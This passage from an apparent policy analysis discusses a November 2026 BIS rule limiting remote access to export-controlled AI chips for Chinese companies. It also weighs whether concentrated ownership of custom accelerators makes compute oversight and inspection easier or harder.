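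These figures apply to features that need new circuits, such as a protected counter. Faster design helps less with location checks, because a firmware update can add them to many existing chips. None of this happens without a requirement, since designers in a hurry have little reason to add features that customers haven't asked for.

### Control over remote use

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an accelerator could often rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rule of 19 November narrows that exemption. Its purpose, as stated in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence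 Technology* (2026), is to stop firms using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule's limit, 12 million TPP supplied to Chinese companies, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It covers all chips that are on the control list and subject to American export rules, regardless of who designed them or whether they were ever sold. An operator can therefore total a mixed stock by multiplying the number of each type of chip by its TPP and adding the results. For instance, 400 H200s and 120 Jalapeños come to 12.8 million, which exceeds the limit, although neither group would alone.

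BIS also requires a licence for some changes made after export. If a data centre first serves permitted customers and later supplies Chinese companies above the limit, the party making the change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. According to Morrison Foerster, an American chip isn't exempt when it is put inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value. This matters for custom accelerators, which usually reach a data centre inside a complete system.

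The limit is low compared with the thresholds for training. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, 12 million TPP provides 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take almost 13 months. The rule therefore applies to developers much smaller than the largest. It may also restrict much ordinary inference, though recommender systems are exempt.

Enforcement depends on what firms know about their customers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centres, foundries and exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns the companies they supply. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. It lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

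The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, and firms can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres to be major subjects of those comments. They also say some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule will probably have the least effect on chips that Chinese foundries make for data centres in China, where BIS has few ways to check compliance or punish violations.

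### A few large owners or many designs

Custom chips could make oversight easier if a few large companies own most of them. A government can talk to five companies more easily than to thousands of buyers and resellers, and can require each company to keep a complete list of its chips. Inspectors can then check each list by sampling. If 1 percent of the chips on a list were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, whether the list had 10,000 entries or 800,000. Because each owner's list needs its own sample, inspectors would have to check 6,000 chips for 20 owners and 150,000 for 500.

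The opposite view is that variety takes away the evidence outsiders use. Nvidia's chips have prices, datasheets and thousands of customers who measure them. With an in-house chip, the owner may be the only source for how many exist, how fast they are and what work they do. A few large owners also have the money and political influence to resist inspection, and the chips they keep in the United States fall outside the export rules and the Chip Security Act.

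The first view seems stronger for governments that can compel answers, because a company can't build a gigawatt of chips without leaving records at foundries, memory makers and power suppliers. Independent researchers lose more, since they depend on what firms publish. The first view would be weaker if cheap design led hundreds of smaller firms to order their own accelerators. An order of 25,000 chips might justify a cheaper design. A buyer with that many Jalapeño-class accelerators would own more than 100 times the computing power at which the remote-access rule applies, so a government couldn't safely leave such buyers out of its count.
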